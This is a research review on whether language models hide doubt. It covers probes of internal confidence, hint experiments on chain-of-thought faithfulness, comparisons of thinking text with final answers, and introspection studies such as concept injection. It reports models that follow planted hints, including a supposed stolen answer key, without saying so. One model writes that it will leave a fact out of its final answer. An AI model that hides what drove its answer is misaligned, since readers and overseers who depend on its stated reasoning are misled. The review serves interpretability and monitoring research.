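Xi and colleagues tried to close the gap between stated and internal confidence by training. They had Qwen3-14B answer many trivia questions 20 times each and used their probe to score the answers. When asked which British city was the first to be European City of Culture, in 1990, the model answered York and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe estimated a 0.665 probability that York was right, so the researchers changed only the stated number, replacing 85 with 66 both in the reasoning and after the answer. They then used another language model to select examples in which the wording still suited the new number, and trained a model on them.

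The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions was 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original model. On the other three sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the same kind of examples without changing the numbers brought almost no improvement, so almost all of the improvement came from the new numbers.

The experiment rules out one explanation of the original ratings, that a model of this kind can't state well-calibrated numbers. It also makes a mundane explanation more likely, that training doesn't directly reward accurate ratings. Xi and colleagues note that reasoning models are usually rewarded for each correct answer, and that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded one.

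This doesn't show that the original model had a doubt and left it out. The probe read that model's activations, but the model that learned to state the new numbers was a base version that had not been through the same later training. It may have learned a new skill, matching numbers to kinds of question. A new employee could learn from a table of past failures to write "66%" on certain reports, and we would learn nothing about what earlier employees had privately thought. Replacing the individual scores with the average score for each question worked even better, with an ECE of 0.099 on the other sets. This suggests that the training conveys how hard a question is more than any doubt about a particular answer.

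One result does suggest that the trained model used information it already had. Training on how often the original model answered each question correctly produced a less well-calibrated model than training on the probe's scores, even though the measured rates were better estimates of accuracy. Xi and colleagues explain that the probe's scores reflect what the activations encode, which the trained model can learn to state, whereas measured accuracy also includes variation that it could only memorize. This is plausible, but the probe's scores might also be easier to learn because they are more closely related to the question's wording. Training on scores from a classifier given only the question would help to distinguish these explanations.

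Training can also improve calibration for reasons largely unrelated to the intended signal. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that training with a direction meant to represent ambiguity improved calibration, but random directions also helped, though less. Showing that a trained model states its own internal estimate would require testing whether it has access to that estimate.

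## Comparing written reasoning with the computation behind it

Researchers compare a model's chain of thought, as well as its confidence ratings, with what happens inside the model. They call a chain of thought *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer, and they usually test this by looking for an influence on the answer that the reasoning leaves out. A model can leave out an influence without doubting its answer, so a low faithfulness score doesn't by itself mean that the model hid a doubt.

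### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can rarely see what determined an answer, but they can add an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options of the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the order and argued for whichever answer they had picked, including wrong ones.

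Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of cue, or *hint*. Young (2026) repeated their experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 models whose weights are public. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
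3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

(kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all kept cases)

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and is mentioned in the written reasoning for 10 of those 40, the mention rate is 25%. The other 60 answers are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

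Young tested six hints on 498 questions about academic subjects and graduate-level science. If the target option was C, for example, one hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Others claimed that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader expected C, or that someone had found C by gaining unauthorized access to the answer key. A fifth put C in a metadata tag labelled as the answer key, and the sixth moved the target option to first place. Across nearly 36,000 runs with hints, the five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option.

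Young reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own rates were mostly much higher. The table shows them as judged by two methods. One combined keyword patterns with a panel of three language models, and the other relied on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, keywords and panel | Hint acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
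|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

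Model size explained only about 7% of the variation in the Sonnet figures. The kind of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in both experiments, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possibly updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Any of these could affect the rate, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

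Results also depend on the model generation. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention cues considerably more often than other models. The test becomes less informative when a model stops following hints, because few cases remain after the third step. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in prompts much less often than earlier models, "and in some settings essentially not at all".

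### What counts as an acknowledgement

The two columns of the table are based on the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines the disagreement between them. The keyword patterns alone found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the patterns and the panel together in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models by one method and seventh by another.

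The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement 97.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 found one 53.9% of the time. In 883 cases, only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. If the reasoning begins "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C on medical grounds, a keyword search counts it because it contains the word "professor". Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, which this example does not do. The patterns and panel therefore measure whether the reasoning tells the reader that the hint was there, while Claude Sonnet 4's judgments measure whether it tells the reader that the hint made a difference.

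Young doesn't claim that either method is right, and had no human labels to check them against. The stricter standard seems closer to what is needed for judging whether a report misleads its reader, since the reader can already see the prompt and wants to know what the answer is based on. But applying it requires one language model to judge what another's argument depends on, and that judgement can easily be wrong.

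### When the reasoning leaves out the cue

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any account a few paragraphs long has to leave things out. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the reasoning failed it. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that failed.

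One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. When the reasoning did not mention the hint, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. Another test adjusts the model to make it "unlearn" a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases where the test was possible. These results show that the written reasoning contributed to some answers, but not that it named the main influence on them. Reasoning can help to produce an answer while omitting the hint that prompted it.

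Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the hint would surface if the model wrote its reasoning several times. If *c* of *n* samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* samples drawn from them does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 4 mentions in 20 samples, one sample has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint, but a set of five has a 72% chance of containing a mention. For the professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b came close to 90% with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

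They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the formula produces a rise for any hint that the model sometimes mentions, and someone who reads a single chain of thought gets only the single-sample rate. The flat results for metadata and visual markers are more informative, because they suggest that models almost never mention some influences.

A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test of the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the effect passed through text that never mentioned the hint. For example, the professor's opinion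 might lead a model to discuss the evidence for C at length and the evidence for B only briefly. The model would then have written down the evidence that influenced its answer without explaining why it emphasized that evidence.

People also give sincere explanations that leave out something that influenced them. A juror may believe a witness because of the witness's confident voice, then explain the verdict by the facts of the case. The explanation is incomplete, but the juror isn't hiding anything, because they never noticed that the voice influenced them. A model that doesn't mention a hint may also have failed to notice the hint's influence, and the hint experiment can't rule this out. Testing whether models can notice such influences at all requires experiments on introspection.

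Barez and colleagues reply that faithful reasoning must disclose all the critical causes of an answer, though it needn't describe every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer is clearly a critical cause. They are right about what readers need, because a doctor who relies on a model's explanation is misled by such an omission whether or not the model had access to what it left out. But their claim is weaker than saying that the model concealed the cause, which would require it to have had that access.

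Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers traced the computation itself. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. This is closer to hidden doubt than failing to mention a professor is, because the written steps look like an independent calculation but could not have revealed an error in the hint, so they give the reader more assurance than the computation supports. However, nothing in Barez and colleagues' account of the trace indicates that the model represented 4 as doubtful.

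### Comparing the thinking text with the final answer

Reasoning models produce a long passage of thinking and a final answer, and many readers see only the answer. Comparing the two requires no access to activations. Young (2026) compared them in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, using the same questions and models. In 10,506 responses that chose the hinted wrong option, a program searched the thinking and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

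| Thinking text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the thinking text contained the information that the answer omitted. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, with DeepSeek-R1 at 23.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a relevant keyword, although 93.0% of its thinking texts did.

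Most of these cases still concern influences, but a few that Young quotes contain real doubts. Asked an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash went through the relevant facts in its thinking text and noted that they "would make answer A correct". It then chose C because the supposed answer key listed C, and its whole answer was that letter. Someone who read only the answer would not know that the model had argued for a different option in its thinking text.

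In answering a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its thinking text that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. The hint pointed to D, and the model defended D in its answer with a physiological explanation, involving diluted urine, that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in one thinking text that it would not state "'D is false' in the final reasoning to avoid confusion". These examples meet the condition of conflict better than most evidence from probes, because both the reservation and the confident answer are written out. They come from a close reading of just over 60 responses, so they show that such omissions occur but not how often.

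The overall figure of 55.4% is a poor guide to how often models leave out a doubt, because the prompts told them to select exactly one answer. A single letter satisfies that instruction but cannot mention a hint or a doubt. In 447 of the 452 cases where GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint about the grader, its answer left out the thinking in this way. Asking for an answer with a short justification and any reservations would separate the effect of the format from a tendency to leave things out.

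The keyword search is also biased toward the longer text, because its keywords included "source", "pattern", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in several thousand words of thinking about a science question without referring to the hint. About 6.5% of responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer, but Young estimates that this added at most about three percentage points to the overall figure.

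Young stresses the contrast between 5,820 cases in which only the thinking text mentioned the hint and 48 in which only the answer did. Much of this imbalance follows from the fact that thinking texts mention hints far more often than answers do. If mentions in the two texts were unrelated, one would expect about 6,194 thinking-only cases, which is more than the number observed. So models were somewhat more likely to mention the hint in the answer when they had mentioned it in their thinking.

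A model's written reasoning is itself a report. A doubt that appears there is good evidence that the model can express the doubt, but the doubt may not have affected the computation in the way the text describes.

### Comparing activations with the thinking text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for information that had not yet appeared in the thinking text. They tried three methods of predicting each model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from the early part of its reasoning.

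The first was a probe. A linear probe on the activations at a single token did little better than guessing, probably because no one token in a long text reliably carries the answer. They therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token. For activations hₜ at token *t*, it computes

z = Σₜ aₜ W hₜ, with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The vector q determines which tokens count, the weights aₜ add up to 1, and W turns the activations into a score for each of the four options. The second method, *forced answering*, cut the reasoning off at some point and made the model answer immediately. The third was a *monitor*, another language model that read the reasoning so far and named the answer the reasoning had reached, or reported that there was none yet.

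On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified the difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the internal method's.

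| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order", for example, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

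In *Reasoning Theater*, the written reasoning conveys less certainty than the model's internal estimate would support. The condition of conflict requires the reverse, a report that conveys more certainty than the estimate would support. The paper is therefore not evidence that models hide their doubts.

The probe predicts which option the model will choose, not whether that option is right, so a confident prediction doesn't show that the model is confident in its answer. If a student always guesses C when lost, an observer can predict the answer with complete confidence even though the student is unsure. Boppana and colleagues show that early predictions are usually good answers as well. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy and cut the text by 80%. This supports the idea that the extra text was often unnecessary, on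 average and on easy questions.

The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. It could withhold an answer until the text had indicated one, while the probe always had to pick an option and was trained on labelled examples. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained to predict the final answer from the text alone, which might use cues such as the reasoning describing one option in more detail than the rest.

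Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that a model's early commitment to an answer can also shape its reasoning. Their linear probes read the activations just before the reasoning began and predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer in more than half of the cases. When steering pushed a model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, and sometimes drew a conclusion that did not follow from true premises. The resulting text can look like careful support for an answer that the model had already settled on. Again, the model may not have had any doubts that it left out of its reasoning, because steering changed the same internal state that the probe used to predict the answer.

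### Does written hesitation reflect internal uncertainty?

Reasoning text often contains phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". Their presence or absence is useful evidence about a model's doubt only if it depends on the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues studied 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to MMLU-Redux questions. In the 215 responses where the probe stayed at or above 90% from start to finish, 2.0% of the steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the other responses.

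Written hesitation is therefore a weak sign of uncertainty. According to the paper's summary, these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that only about doubles. The timing of hesitation relative to jumps in the probe's reading was also inconsistent. On the same questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common shortly after a jump as at other times. On harder questions this pattern disappeared, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written hesitation tended to come first. The results changed considerably with the length of the window and how large a jump had to be to count.

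Some individual responses are better evidence that a model writes down a change of mind when it happens. When asked about a line of Python code, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe assigned that answer 90% confidence. At step 38, the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and the probe's reading moved to the correct option at about the same point.

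### How often commitment and text coincide

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when models commit to an answer internally with when they write it, using nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the *logit lens*, which converts activations from inside the network directly into token probabilities, as if no further layers followed. They counted a model as committed at a step if the right answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and recorded whether the right answer had already appeared in the text. They measured agreement as the share of steps at which these two labels matched.

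Suppose a chain of thought has ten steps, the model is committed to its answer from step 3 onwards, and the text first states that answer at step 8. The labels match at steps 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, so the agreement is 50%. The average agreement across all models and problem sets was 61.9%. This figure only compares when the model commits to an answer with when the text states it, so it doesn't mean that the text is false 38.1% of the time.

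Agreement depended more on the problems than on the model. Across models, it ranged from 4.4% to 36.5% on ProsQA, a planning test, and from 69.5% to 81.2% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond result fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that text and internal state move together on hard science questions. Li and colleagues also report that agreement was lowest where written reasoning improved accuracy most (correlation −0.42), which seems to conflict with that finding. However, the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA and was not statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of values.

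Li and colleagues' detectors classified 58.0% of the mismatches as *confabulated steps*, in which the text continues while the measure of commitment hardly moves. They interpret these steps as text written after the model has already decided. In support of this, replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answer practically unchanged, and cutting the reasoning off there led to better answers than cutting it off at random. But the definition requires only that the measure be steady during a mismatch, so it could also cover steps where the measure stays low after the right answer has appeared in the text, for instance in a list of options. 85% of the confabulated steps did not trigger the detector for clearly early commitment, so the interpretation may not fit all of them.

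*Contradictory states* are steps where the measure and the text disagree with high confidence. Their share rose from 7.1% in Qwen2.5-32B to 28.9% in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They correlated strongly with early commitment (0.94), so most of them seem to be steps where the model could already give the right answer but the text had not yet stated it, rather than signs of hidden doubt. The measure tracks only the right answer, so it can't detect a model's doubts about a wrong answer it is about to give.

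### Reasoning that the model needs

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defends written reasoning on practical grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor a model, not whether it contains everything relevant to a decision. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task requires it to remember intermediate results or plan ahead. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, but if it must work out a complicated clue in several steps, it has to write those steps down.

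METR gave models clues to questions that the models could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Most hints in the experiments by Young and by Zaman and Srivastava are much simpler and state or mark the answer outright, so the two sets of results are compatible.

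In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of the reasoning to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the sets, but errors still led to wrong answers more often on hard reasoning than on general knowledge when Jia and Mu made the same kind of change to both. Difficult tasks therefore seem to make models rely more on what they write.

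METR's argument is reassuring about monitoring complex plans, but less so about monitoring doubt. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to register that a question is hard. In Kale's experiments, probes could partly predict errors before the model had written anything. Such a signal could influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning, as the professor's opinion can. METR's argument applies to doubt mainly when the doubt gives the model more work to do, such as recalculating a result or comparing two sources.

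### Errors that the text corrects without comment

The written reasoning can leave out influences on the answer, which the hint experiments count, and certainty, which is mostly what the comparisons between activations and text reveal. Silent corrections are a better place to look for unstated doubt. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the change, so at some point the computation overrode the written figure.

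In Jia and Mu's experiment on school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B ignored an inserted error and returned to the correct reasoning in 94.5% of continuations, and explicitly pointed out the error in 1.6%. A language model classified the corrections as silent or explicit, and the split depends on the instructions it received. Two people who checked a sample from all the tasks judged many of the corrections labelled explicit to be silent.

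A model can silently correct an error without judging that the written step is wrong. It could work out the number again from the question, get 13 and never compare it with the 16 it wrote. Jia and Mu trained probes that could tell silent corrections from explicit ones and from errors that spread, so the activations carry some information about which will happen. But steering along a single probe direction did not change the outcome, and a combination of eight directions changed it in only about a quarter of the cases in which the error had spread, so there is little evidence that the model uses this information.

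Yuan and colleagues' error probe is better suited to finding doubt than Boppana and colleagues' probe, because it predicts whether a solution is wrong rather than which answer the model will give. Researchers could insert a mistake into a chain of thought and check whether an error probe's reading rises there, even when the text that follows does not mention the mistake. If it did, and a classifier given only the text could not match the probe, the next step would be to raise or lower the signal and see whether the model starts or stops writing "wait, that can't be right".

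## Whether a model has access to its own assessment

A model can withhold a doubt only if it could have reported it. To test whether models can report their internal states, researchers have begun to alter those states and then ask the models about them. Some models can sometimes report some of the planted states. No study appears to have tested whether a model has the same access to its own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

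### Why a true self-report proves little

A model that correctly says the third step of its proof may be wrong could have found the gap by rereading the proof, as any other reader could, or learned from its training text that steps of this kind often fail. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the simpler example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, but only because its training taught it to say so.

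A model has *introspective access* to an internal state only if that state shapes the model's report about it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects the two. This definition requires neither consciousness nor a special inner sense, so an experimenter can apply it to a machine by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too.

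The objection is that this definition is too broad. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks tokens, and a high temperature makes the text erratic. If a model reads its own erratic text and reports that its temperature is high, the report is true, and the setting caused it through the text. But anyone else who read the text could have concluded the same. Lindsey writes that Song and colleagues therefore want access to be privileged, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition and requires that the state influence the report internally, without passing through text the model has already written.

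Lindsey also requires that the model represent the fact that it has a thought before it reports the thought. Otherwise, a network could give a correct report without having registered anything about its own state. For example, if a network were stimulated so that it was about to produce the word "love" and then asked what it was thinking about, it could begin with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love". Lindsey concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

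The stricter definition suits the question of hidden doubt better. If a model could detect its doubt only by rereading its answer, readers could detect it the same way, so the doubt would not be hidden.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

In an early test, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign of privileged access.

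Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raise two objections in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. First, the models showed strong signs of introspection only after extra training, so the result is weak evidence about models without that training. Second, two models can differ in their training data and in how they learn, so one may predict the other badly just because they are different kinds of model.

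They therefore tested models without extra training, using direct questions about language. A model's token probabilities show which of two sentences it treats as more likely, so its answers can be checked against them. If the model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. According to Lindsey's summary, they found no advantage beyond what one would expect from every model being most similar to itself. This result concerns knowledge of language, and access to confidence could be different, but it shows that similarity can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge.

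Other experiments suggest that models have some kind of self-knowledge. Lindsey describes one in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different attributes. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. This report can't come from rereading a transcript, but it describes a lasting disposition rather than a passing state such as doubt about an answer.

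Lindsey also mentions a case study in which the mechanism a model used to recognize whether it knew about a person or thing seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved the facts. The statement "I don't know much about her" could then be correct even if the model hadn't examined what it had retrieved.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's main experiment avoids the problem of comparing models by changing the internal state directly, a method he calls *concept injection*. To get a vector for the concept of bread, he records the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average of the activations for other words. He then tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply,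 he changes the activations h at one layer to

h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. A trial counts as a success if the model claims to detect a thought before it has named the concept, and then names it correctly. The order matters because, up to that point, the model has written nothing from which it could infer the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

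Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. He also tested whether a vector for a concept such as bread makes the model more likely to mention bread, and to claim detection only as a way to bring it up. For this test, the prompt invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then they led to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

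The ability to detect injections depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Models that had not been through the later stages of training detected injections no more often than they gave false alarms.

In about four-fifths of the trials, Opus 4.1 failed to report a state that the experimenter knew was there. A model that reports no doubt about an answer may therefore still have doubt that it cannot report.

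A second experiment more directly examines a model's assessment of its own answers. Lindsey asked a model to say what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector representing that word to the model's activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model's judgment of its answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, which is necessary for access. The invented reasons show that a model can have access to one fact about its answer and still give a false account of how the answer arose.

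Lindsey suggests that the simplest explanation is a set of separate, narrow mechanisms, one of which may detect activations that don't fit their context. If so, the injection experiments could provide little evidence about doubt, because doubt about a difficult answer fits its context, unlike the concept of bread in a conversation about injected thoughts. In the 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey also warns that it isn't obvious how philosophers' definitions of introspection should apply to mechanisms in a transformer.

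### Replications in open models

Lindsey worked with Anthropic's models, so outside researchers could not inspect the models' internal states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the experiment extensively in open models and adds controls for a tendency to say yes in this set-up. The results depended strongly on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after all the controls. The paper also revises its earlier reading of one of these controls, which suggests that such data are hard to interpret.

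Detecting an injection and identifying its content may be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that models can detect that something is unusual but often make up which concept it was. If the same is true of hidden doubt, a model might be able to report that something about an answer is off, but not that the date is wrong or even that the problem concerns the answer's truth.

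The same review presents an argument for taking reports of detection seriously. Injecting a vector for bread can make a model write "bread" without any self-monitoring, because the vector directly promotes that word. But the vector has no connection to the idea of an injection, so a model's report that it detected one is harder to explain as a side effect.

Measuring only a model's words may underestimate what it can access. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looks for weaker signals in the logits. With a document about introspection in the prompt, Qwen-72B was 88.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for the smaller Qwen-32B. The same kind of document had the opposite effect on Llama-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In all three models, the signal weakened in the final layers. Villuri and colleagues' small model also had a verdict that its answers did not convey, and introspective reports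 may lose information in a similar way just before the output.

### The Jacobian lens

Injection experiments test one concept at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) try to find everything a model could report at a given moment. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, refines the logit lens, which Li and colleagues used, by accounting for how later layers transform the activations.

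The J-lens measures how a small change in the activations affects later outputs, averaged across contexts. Suppose a slight push in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.4 in a nature article, 0.2 in a children's story and 0.3 in a crossword, for an average effect of 0.3. A push in another direction raises the logit by 0.9 in the article but lowers it by 0.5 in the story and 0.4 in the crossword, so its average effect is zero. Averaging therefore keeps the first direction, which generally disposes the model to produce "spider", and discards the second, which does so only in one setting.

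A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with an entry for the influence of every number in one vector on every number in another. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token *t*, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation vector h, they calculate

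softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where *norm* rescales the vector and W contains the stored lists that the model uses to score its vocabulary. The result is a ranking of tokens, and the top few usually describe what the model is poised to put into words, even if it never does.

Every token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of an activation vector accounts for at most about 10% of the variance. J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they just predict the next token.

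### What a model can report and what bypasses report

If a J-lens vector represents something the model can report, changing it should change the report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" near the top, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

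To test whether any direction that represents rugby would have had the same effect, the researchers took concept vectors of the kind Lindsey used and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they scaled the two parts to equal strength, the J-space parts brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while the remainders did so in 5%. When they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the effect of the remainders fell to zero.

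A small group of attention heads forms part of the route from state to report by copying J-space content from one token to later ones. In a version of the injection experiment, disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 54% to 9%, and disabling random heads did not reduce it.

The same vectors take part in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the spider, and the lens shows "spider" although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

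Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space, even when it uses the same information. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another, it read lines of text of a certain width, and they replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.
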